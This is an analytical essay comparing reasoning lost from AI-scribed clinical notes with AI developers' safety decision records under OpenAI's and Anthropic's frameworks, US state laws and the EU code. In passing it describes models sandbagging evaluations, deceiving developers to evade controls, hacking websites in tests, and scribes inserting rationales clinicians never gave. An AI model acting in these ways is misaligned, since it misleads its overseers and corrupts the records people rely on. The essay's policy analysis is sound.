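Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined the edits in 200 notes written between September 2024 and August 2025. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders and 26% involved diagnoses. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded, as when a clinician turned "due to" into "likely due to". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 pairs of drafted and signed sections. Where clinicians replaced text, they added hedges more often than they removed them.

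Some of those hedges probably made the notes more faithful by restoring doubt that the clinician had voiced and the software had left out. Others were defensive. One specialist in the Irvine interviews had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis proved wrong. Researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of hedge just by comparing texts.

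### Length and billing

AI scribes do not necessarily make notes longer. Emergency notes at Stanford were 690 characters shorter when doctors used one, though doctors chose when to use it and may have picked simpler cases. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, an April 2026 review, cautions that shorter notes may be more efficient or may omit relevant information. In tests by Draper and colleagues, the length of a summary depended mostly on which AI scribe produced it. A consultation of about 5 minutes and one of about 11 produced summaries of similar length, and longer summaries did not reliably contain fewer errors.

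The evidence on billing points toward higher payments. Researchers at UCSF followed 1,565 physicians from January 2023 to April 2025 and found that those who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more relative value units per week, the units in which Medicare measures a doctor's work. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. Becker's reports that the researchers could not tell whether the doctors had provided more care or documented it more fully. An accompanying editorial put the rise in patient visits at 2.8%, which allows a rough division:

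1.058 ÷ 1.028 ≈ 1.029

Billing per visit rose by about 2.9%, and roughly half of the total increase in billing came from seeing more patients. The rest could reflect sicker patients, more procedures or fuller notes.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that six health systems with AI scribes shifted toward billing visits at higher levels between 2018 and 2024. This is weak evidence that scribes caused the shift, because billing levels also rose after Medicare's 2021 payment reform. Companies now market scribes partly as a way to increase revenue. *Policy brief*, a December 2025 article on scribes and coding, quotes one vendor's claim that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

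Some of the Irvine clinicians recorded their reasoning partly because it helped to justify the bill. They added diagnoses they had considered and treatments they had discussed but not chosen. A vendor could train an AI scribe to add such passages automatically, even when the clinician had considered no other options.

### Better notes in a Kenyan trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve what clinicians write about diagnosis in their notes comes from a trial of a different kind of tool, an AI adviser. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the adviser. The adviser, built on OpenAI's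 GPT-4o, read what the officer typed rather than listening to the visit. It suggested diagnoses and treatments, and showed a green, yellow or red signal according to how serious a problem it had found.

Experts reviewed 2,000 of the notes. With the AI adviser, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for comprehensiveness. Patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high in the AI group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so a modest benefit remains possible.

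The better ratings have several possible explanations. A red signal might have made an officer think of pneumonia, examine the chest again and change the treatment, in which case the better note would accurately reflect better thinking. Or the officer might have already thought of pneumonia and only needed a reminder to write it down. The software also let officers copy its suggestions into the note, so it may have written some of the text that impressed the experts.

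Officers fully followed the AI adviser's advice in 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that the experts reviewed, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232, although the experts considered 918 of the outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. An officer could therefore have pasted a sound explanation into the note and then treated the patient on other grounds. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the officers' entries, the adviser's outputs and the ratings for the 2,000 cases. Other researchers could then measure how much of each note matches the adviser's wording, and whether the ratings still favor the AI group without the matching notes.

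### A correct reason that was not the doctor's

Return to the doctor who puts off the X-ray only because the radiology department has closed, but this time with a scribe recording. The doctor says only, "We'll leave the X-ray for now and do one if you're still coughing in four weeks." The scribe has also heard about the patient's smoking history, her clear chest and her new drug, and it drafts this:

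> Chest X-ray deferred because patient has never smoked, lungs are clear and timing suggests lisinopril cough. X-ray if cough persists at four weeks.

Guo and colleagues warn that AI drafts may infer a rationale when nobody states one aloud. A doctor who agrees with every medical point in the note may then sign it with the inferred rationale included.

The note contains good written reasoning, which a rubric would reward. Its facts about the patient are accurate, and only the word "because" is wrong. The note leaves out the circumstance that decided the matter, so it is not faithful. A researcher with a recording would still think it complete, since nobody mentioned the radiology department.

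Doctors could always write a respectable reason in place of the real one, but they had to think of it themselves, and some would have noticed that it wasn't true. With an AI scribe, the doctor only has to approve the draft. A careful doctor would notice a wrong dose but may miss a false reason because it looks sensible. The doctor may even come to remember that reason as the real one, much as the family doctors in Plymouth sincerely named considerations that their prescribing did not reflect. No scribe study has tested whether this happens.

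The doctor's signature may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether waiting was safe. Signing arguably makes the reason the doctor's own, because the doctor has read the argument, accepts it and takes responsibility for it, and it may guide what the doctor does in four weeks. But if fifty evening patients have notes like this one, a hospital manager who wants to know why the clinic finds lung tumors late will read fifty sound medical reasons for waiting and never learn that the department closes too early.

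*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (April 2026) proposes that scribes ask doctors to confirm or refine key conclusions instead of filling them in automatically. Refining might help, but confirming is little different from signing, since the doctor would still see the software's answer first. A blank field labeled "Why not today?" would be safer if the doctor had to fill it in before seeing the draft. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Yale medical students followed this order, writing their own notes before seeing the AI's. The quality of their notes barely changed afterwards, but the first versions preserved what each student had thought without help.

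Writing first may also protect the doctor's judgment. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, from September 2026, describes writing a note as a way to organize thoughts and find gaps in knowledge. A doctor who starts to type why the X-ray can wait may realize that the closed department is a poor reason and send the woman to another hospital that evening. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, from June 2026, raises the concern that trainees who start with scribes may never develop this skill, but acknowledges the long-term effects are still unclear.

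## AI safety decision records: what the rules require and what judgment they must hold

A doctor can decide to put off an X-ray in a few seconds, without telling anyone. Before releasing a model, a frontier developer has to test it, show the results to a group of people and get an executive's approval, and employees write reports along the way. The developer's reasoning is therefore easier to record than the doctor's, because much of it already happens in meetings and documents. The way the company organizes the decision and what the law makes it write down determine how much of that reasoning reaches a record outsiders can use.

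### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one such procedure in detail. It covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has a High threshold, above which OpenAI will not release a model without sufficient safeguards, and a Critical threshold, above which it requires safeguards even during development.

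Before a release, staff run automated tests. For each test, they set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached a dangerous level, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

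If the model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers how the harm could happen, the protections against each route, the evidence that those protections work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of this information. The group then recommends release, requests more evidence or proposes different conditions. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

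OpenAI promises to document the group's "decision and reasoning", but that passage does not mention leadership's reasons. Suppose leadership rejected the group's advice because a rival was about to launch a similar model. Even a complete record of the group's discussion would omit that reason. Similarly, the interns on Australian surgical rounds wrote the notes, but someone more senior made the decisions. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for the deployment decision and any other decisive context. That would cover leadership's reasons, although the company may redact or summarize what it publishes.

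### Where judgment enters

Test scores can make this procedure look mechanical. But OpenAI writes that the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An invented record, shorter than a real one would be, shows what that judgment might involve:

> We decided to release the model with biology safeguards on. It scored 52% on the laboratory troubleshooting test and 57% with better tools. Both scores are below our line of 60%, but outside users will probably get a few more points within months, so we treated the line as crossed. Testers we hired got past the filter twice in 300 hours. We fixed both gaps and expect there are others. We are relying on monitoring to catch misuse within a day, and the argument for release fails if that slips to a week. An outside virologist found the model's advice uncomfortably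 good and wanted a laboratory trial first. We went ahead without one because it would take four months and we would have used the same safeguards whatever it found.

The company could have written instead that the model scored 52% against a threshold of 60%, that testers spent 300 hours attacking the filter, and that it consulted an outside virologist. All of that would be true, but a reader would conclude that the model was not dangerous and that the virologist had no objection.

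The score depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability. OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could achieve, using the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available supporting software. Even so, it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. A model might also do badly on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Where that is a risk, OpenAI's framework suggests a test method that overcomes it, or a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. Two careful groups could therefore see the same 52% and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

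Judging whether a safeguard will hold is also partly guesswork. Testers can count the attacks that worked, but not the ones nobody has thought of, and OpenAI gives no number for when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under the framework, the group must also make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so delay is a legitimate consideration. A faithful record would show when delay influenced the decision, as the four months did in the invented record.

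An expert's unease may be the hardest of these things to weigh. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for independent opinions as part of the evidence, but OpenAI sets no rule for how much they should count. The virologist might not be able to explain exactly what was wrong, just as experienced doctors reach some diagnoses without conscious reasoning. The group could reasonably give less weight to a worry that no test supports. But unless someone records the worry and the reason for overruling it, nobody can later check whether that was a mistake.

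### What the American state laws require

*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews its tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law counts an incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

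When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Normally every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

These rules mostly require companies to disclose procedures and results. Here, the company would probably have to disclose the 52%, the 60% and the involvement of an outside virologist. It could include its reasons in the summary, but the law does not require it to explain why it thought the results were good enough to release the model. The law does require a company to publish a justification within 30 days if it materially changes its framework, and to describe and justify any redactions in the documents it publishes.

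The company must keep the redacted information for five years. That helps investigators only if the company wrote down information such as the virologist's objection.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company should not be fined for an honest misjudgment. Leaving out the virologist's objection would not clearly break the rule, though writing "we consulted an outside expert" without mentioning the objection might be misleading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also extends protections for whistleblowers, which could matter if an employee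 knew that the published account omitted a serious warning.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Developers must publish frameworks describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and that the attorney general can also enforce parts of it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

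New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone at the company has to judge whether an episode is serious enough to qualify. If they decide it isn't, the company files no report, and their reasons may never reach anyone outside.

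Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

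An auditor may see far more than the public does, but a compliance audit mainly tests whether a company did what it promised. If the company promised in its framework to seek expert opinions, the auditor can confirm that it heard from a virologist without asking whether it was right to overrule her. The auditor can at least check that a written reason exists if the company promised to give one whenever it rejects an expert's advice. The promises in a company's framework may therefore matter as much as the audit requirement.

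Some of the fullest promises to record reasons may be outside the documents that these laws cover. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's law and the European code. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), likewise leaves legal requirements that differ from it to separate documents. This keeps each document focused, but if a company's promise to explain its decisions appears only in the voluntary document, breaking that promise may not count as violating the framework that the law requires the company to follow.

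### What the European code requires

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring a safety decision record. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Companies can sign a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that sets out how. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each signatory agrees to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

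The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside input informed the decision. In the invented record, the sentence about monitoring slipping to a week would meet the requirement to identify such conditions. The paragraph on dissent would go a little further than the code requires, since a company could report that it had received outside input without reporting that it had acted against that input.

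Signatories must keep detailed records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They publish only high-level summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks, so the AI Office will often be the only outside reader of their full reasoning. The code sets no fines, but the European Commission can fine providers for breaking their obligations under the AI Act, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission requests it.

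| Rules | What they mainly ask for | Main readers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Procedures, and summaries of results | Public, state emergency office | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Procedures, and prompt incident reports | Public, financial services department | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Procedures, and an audit of compliance | Public, auditor, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
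| EU code of practice | Results, procedures and reasons for proceeding | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

A decision that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 can test what outsiders learn in practice. The company's policy has a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research, because other dangers could then develop very quickly. A company reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically.

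For the acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. It must be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Twice the rate means two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, which makes the resources behind a model effectively nine times as large:

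normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

No instrument can measure whether this has happened. Anthropic has to compare its progress with two baselines, the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The first cannot be observed. Companies also draw the line differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI research as Critical once a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time to develop that it took in 2024, sustained over several months, or once a superhuman AI researcher exists. The two companies could therefore record different conclusions from the same evidence.

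Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's public position changed. In its August risk report, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration, although METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July. In a filing for its planned public share sale, amended on November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on November 10, it announced that it had done so. It gave as grounds its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not its observations of existing ones. The day before, Anthropic had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".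 Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the research is heading.

The table lists what a faithful record of the November decision would contain and what the public could learn by November 12 from the documents Zinner compared.

| A faithful record would contain | What was public |
|---|---|
| Which part of the threshold Anthropic judged met | The expected pace of progress, not a model that could replace its researchers |
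| The forecast: which models, how much faster and by when | None of these |
| Why automation, and not staff or computing power, explains the speed-up | In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had been key to sustaining it. In November it wrote that AI was already accelerating its research |
| What changed after August, and between November 2 and 10 | The new conclusion, but no explanation in the passages Zinner quotes |
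| Doubts, disagreements and rejected options, such as waiting for more data | Anthropic continues "to assess the underlying data". Zinner quotes no account of dissent or of other options |
| What evidence would reverse the decision | Nothing in the quoted passages |
| What Anthropic will now do | Its policy lists planned measures. The company is "evaluating the implications" and promises further reports |

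A reader can see what Anthropic concluded and what kind of evidence it relied on. Most of the missing items are ones a reader would need to judge whether the conclusion was right. It is as if the doctor had written "cough from lisinopril most likely" but left out when the woman started taking the drug.

Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. Anthropic wrote the filing for investors, who do not need a full scientific argument, and it may have a much better record internally. It also had a reason to keep some evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. An outsider cannot tell which of the missing items Anthropic withheld and which it never wrote down.

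An outsider also can't tell why Anthropic announced the decision when it did. The safety reason for acting on expectations, as Zinner explains, is that by the time tests show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened, so a company that waits for proof may respond too late. But a company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to warn investors early, and some investors may regard faster research as good news. If caution decided the timing, outsiders could expect Anthropic to act just as early on its other thresholds, but if legal advice did, the next early announcement might come only when the company is selling shares again.

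Legal pressure may also have made the filing more candid. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. US courts have sometimes held that a company misleads investors when it describes something that has already occurred as only a possibility. If that was why Anthropic added the admission, it disclosed a past failure out of legal caution, which would normally be expected to keep such failures out of the record.

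The state laws and the European code tie most of their reporting to particular models, whereas this decision was about the pace of progress across models. California's summaries of risks from internal use might cover it, but they go to the state. Anthropic's own policy fits better. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. In each report, the company must explain its reasoning, discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds and say why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also discuss whether some earlier decisions to use models internally still appear reasonable in light of new information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report.

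Anthropic has declared the threshold met without saying that any existing model crosses it, so it is unclear which of the policy's other commitments now apply. For example, the policy requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic's plans for this stage include outside review anyway, so the uncertainty may make little difference to that requirement.

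It could matter more for a commitment about competitors. Anthropic has promised that if it has built or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. A faithful record of the November decision would state whether Anthropic thought this promise applied and what it believed about its rivals' progress.

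## Does the medical experience predict the same for AI safety records?

Anthropic's public filing left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the November decision. One filing can't establish a trend, but the history of clinical notes offers an argument for expecting more records like it:

1. When clinicians write for outside scrutiny and build notes from templates, the notes hold less of their reasoning.
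2. This has four causes: readers can use the text to assign blame, authors get credit for including required items, text costs almost nothing to add, and many readers are not colleagues.
3. AI developers write safety decision records under the same conditions.
4. No difference between medicine and AI development cancels the effect.

If all of this is true, AI safety records will probably lose reasoning too. This is an argument by analogy, so even true premises make the conclusion likely at best.

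### Premise 1: notes lose reasoning under scrutiny

One objection is that medical notes may never have contained much reasoning. Weed could not find the reasons in a paper chart, and British family doctors in a 1994 study left most of their smoking advice out of their notes. The low rubric scores came from electronic notes, so they don't show that notes got worse. If paper notes were just as poor, scrutiny and templates may have done little harm.

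But the premise compares a note with what the same doctor would have written without the pressure, so it can hold even if notes were never good. Some evidence bears on that comparison. Clinicians in Indiana named details they stopped recording after the state banned most abortions. In Portland, the typical office note came to contain more repeated text than new text, which made any reasoning in it harder to find.

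The Indiana clinicians left information out (omission), while the Portland doctors surrounded their new text with more repeated text (dilution). Researchers have measured dilution across millions of notes, but the evidence that legal fear causes omission comes mostly from interviews with small groups of clinicians. Legal risk can also discourage omission, since malpractice insurers urge doctors to write down why they ruled things out. The premise is therefore well supported for dilution but only plausible for omission.

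### Premise 2: blame, credit, cheap text and outside readers are the causes

Notes did not get shorter when Medicare stopped counting documented items in 2021. New Zealand nearly abolished injury lawsuits in 1974, but a midwife there still wrote "screeds and screeds" to protect herself. Perhaps neither the counting nor the lawsuits caused the long, defensive notes.

However, both countries removed one pressure and left others, such as malpractice suits in the United States and official complaints in New Zealand. When several pressures each encourage the same behavior, removing one may change little.

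The weakness of this reply is that anyone who can always point to another pressure never has to give up the premise. Comparisons between places where several conditions differ at once provide better support. For example, American notes were four times as long as foreign notes written with the same company's software, although that comparison cannot separate the effects of payment rules from those of law. The medical evidence would therefore be a good guide for AI developers if they faced all the same pressures, and a weaker one if they faced only some.

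### Premise 3: AI developers write under the same conditions

AI companies now face blame for safety incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each was more than 50 pages long and demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Agencies use such demands to gather evidence before possible litigation. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026)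 reported that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company pitched its share sale to investors.

The FTC can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, including misleading their users. An investigator could use an internal memo in which an engineer doubts a safeguard that the company's marketing praised. The company can prevent that mismatch by publishing the engineer's doubts or by keeping employees from writing such doubts down.

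Members of Congress also read these records. After asking Anthropic about its security incidents in August, Rep. Casar's office sent a second letter listing questions the company had not fully answered. One was whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned that it was at risk of such an incident. A company can answer that question properly only if it has kept records of such warnings, but having more of them on record will make the company look worse.

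The subpoenas and the letter show that the pressure exists, but not that anyone at either company has written differently because of it. Anthropic published its August risk report two months before the subpoenas.

The other conditions hold to varying degrees. State laws give developers a list of things to publish. An AI company can produce text with even less effort than a hospital, because its own models can write it. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a short review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment, though Anthropic labels the review as Claude's. The outside readers include regulators, investors and rival developers, who could use the reasoning to build stronger models. Routine medical notes have no reader comparable to these rivals.

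### What happened to Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closer than most outsiders to comparing a developer's public and private records. It read a private version of the August risk report, and between August 12 and October 29 it also received internal training data and spoke to researchers.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultant's website, compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the rate at which its policy threshold applies. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an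 acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

So the public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but omitted the doubt and understated how close the company was to its threshold. This is like the doctor telling a colleague "cough from lisinopril" and leaving out the tumor. Trade secrecy does not explain the omission well, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review and evidently left the sentence in. The company may have wanted to look safely below the threshold, or someone may have just shortened a paragraph when summarizing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models covered by the report posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the omission did not hide a danger that METR thought was large.

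The private report still contained the doubt that the public version left out, so Anthropic's staff, and any investigator with a subpoena, could find it. By contrast, a defensive doctor who leaves a tumor out of a note omits it from the only record.

METR's separate assessment of the acceleration, published in November, lost far more, because Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions covered METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Readers had to take METR's reasons on trust, "much more than would be ideal", as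 METR put it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on commercial grounds, saying that rivals could learn from the details how to speed up their own research, Brinsa reports.

This was probably not defensive writing. A company trying to avoid blame would cut the embarrassing conclusions and leave the technical detail, and Anthropic did nearly the reverse. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, including its view that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold months earlier. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had redacted nothing from that review, although it could have redacted any part or vetoed publication. That is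 reassuring about this review, but if a developer vetoed one, outsiders might never learn it existed.

Secrecy toward rivals is therefore another cause of missing reasoning, which the medical evidence cannot help predict. Missing reasoning makes a decision just as hard for readers to check whether the author feared a lawyer or a competitor.

An earlier report had a different weakness. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not the argument, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Its complaints included a staff survey with too few respondents and a summary that counted one missing answer as a negative one. The miscount looks more like carelessness than self-protection. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks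 from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, so Anthropic may have had better reasons than the ones it published.

Anthropic has also volunteered bad news. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company could hardly have ignored the incidents, which had already drawn questions from Congress. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind, presuming that the company was not "silently omitting the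 worst of it", which outsiders cannot check from the public text.

### Lawyers and internal records at Meta and Google

A lawsuit about social media provides more direct evidence that lawyers change what technology researchers write. The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta tried to withhold internal documents under attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's requests for legal advice confidential. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that the documents fell under an exception for advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her finding that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research. She wrote that they gave this advice "to specifically limit Meta's potential liability".

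On her account, this is a clear case of defensive documentation. Meta disagreed, saying "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Some of the verbs could also describe honest editing. A lawyer improves the record by telling a researcher to limit a claim to what a survey can support.

Not all judges have followed Williams, who found only probable cause, which is much less than proof. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California decided in January 2026 that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users. The District's appeals court left Williams's ruling in place in July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's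 *Case Updates* (2026). The dispute is about whether the legal advice was improper enough to lose its protection, and a court could rule for Meta on that question even if the lawyers had changed what the researchers wrote.

Companies routinely get such advice. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed in support of Meta's appeal, cites a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Malpractice lawyers give doctors similar guidance about what to keep out of a chart.

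The evidence about Google consists of accusations by its opponents in an antitrust case. In its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022), the Justice Department accused the company of telling employees to misuse attorney-client privilege to hide business documents. Part of the argument concerned emails to lawyers who never answered. Google replied that a lawyer can have many reasons for not answering, and that courts have to assess each document separately.

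In another filing, the Justice Department said that Google's one-to-one chats had history switched off by default, so the software deleted messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched it on. The department said this continued until February 2023, well into the lawsuit. Google pointed to memos telling employees not to use chat for topics in the case, and to save the messages if they did. In June 2023, Judge Amit Mehta found that those memos were privileged, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley.

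A company might delete chats to hide evidence or just to clear out small talk. Either way, if a safety team argues about a release in a chat that is deleted by default the next day, the final document may be the only trace of the argument, even if nobody decided to leave the reasoning out.

Like the malpractice files, these cases came to light through lawsuits, so we cannot infer from them how common such conduct is. They also concern business and research documents that predate the new AI laws. They make it plausible that a large technology company under legal threat would shape its internal records, but they are not evidence that an AI developer has shaped its records of a safety decision.

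### Premise 4: no difference cancels the effect

A frontier developer makes a few major release decisions a year, while a doctor may write dozens of notes a day. In the Portland intensive care unit, residents typed a smaller share of the text on days when they had more notes to write. AI developers can spend weeks on a single report, so they have less need to copy, and their reports should contain less padding. But a company with so few reports can also have a lawyer read every sentence before publication, which no hospital could afford for its daily notes. That should make it easier for the company to leave things out carefully.

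Nobody pays developers for each element they document, either, so they don't face the pressure that American doctors complained about most in the comparison with Norway. Legal checklists could partly replace that pressure, since staff can satisfy a list of required headings without explaining much under any of them. But a developer gains nothing by covering the same heading twice, so the lack of payment per element should also keep reports shorter.

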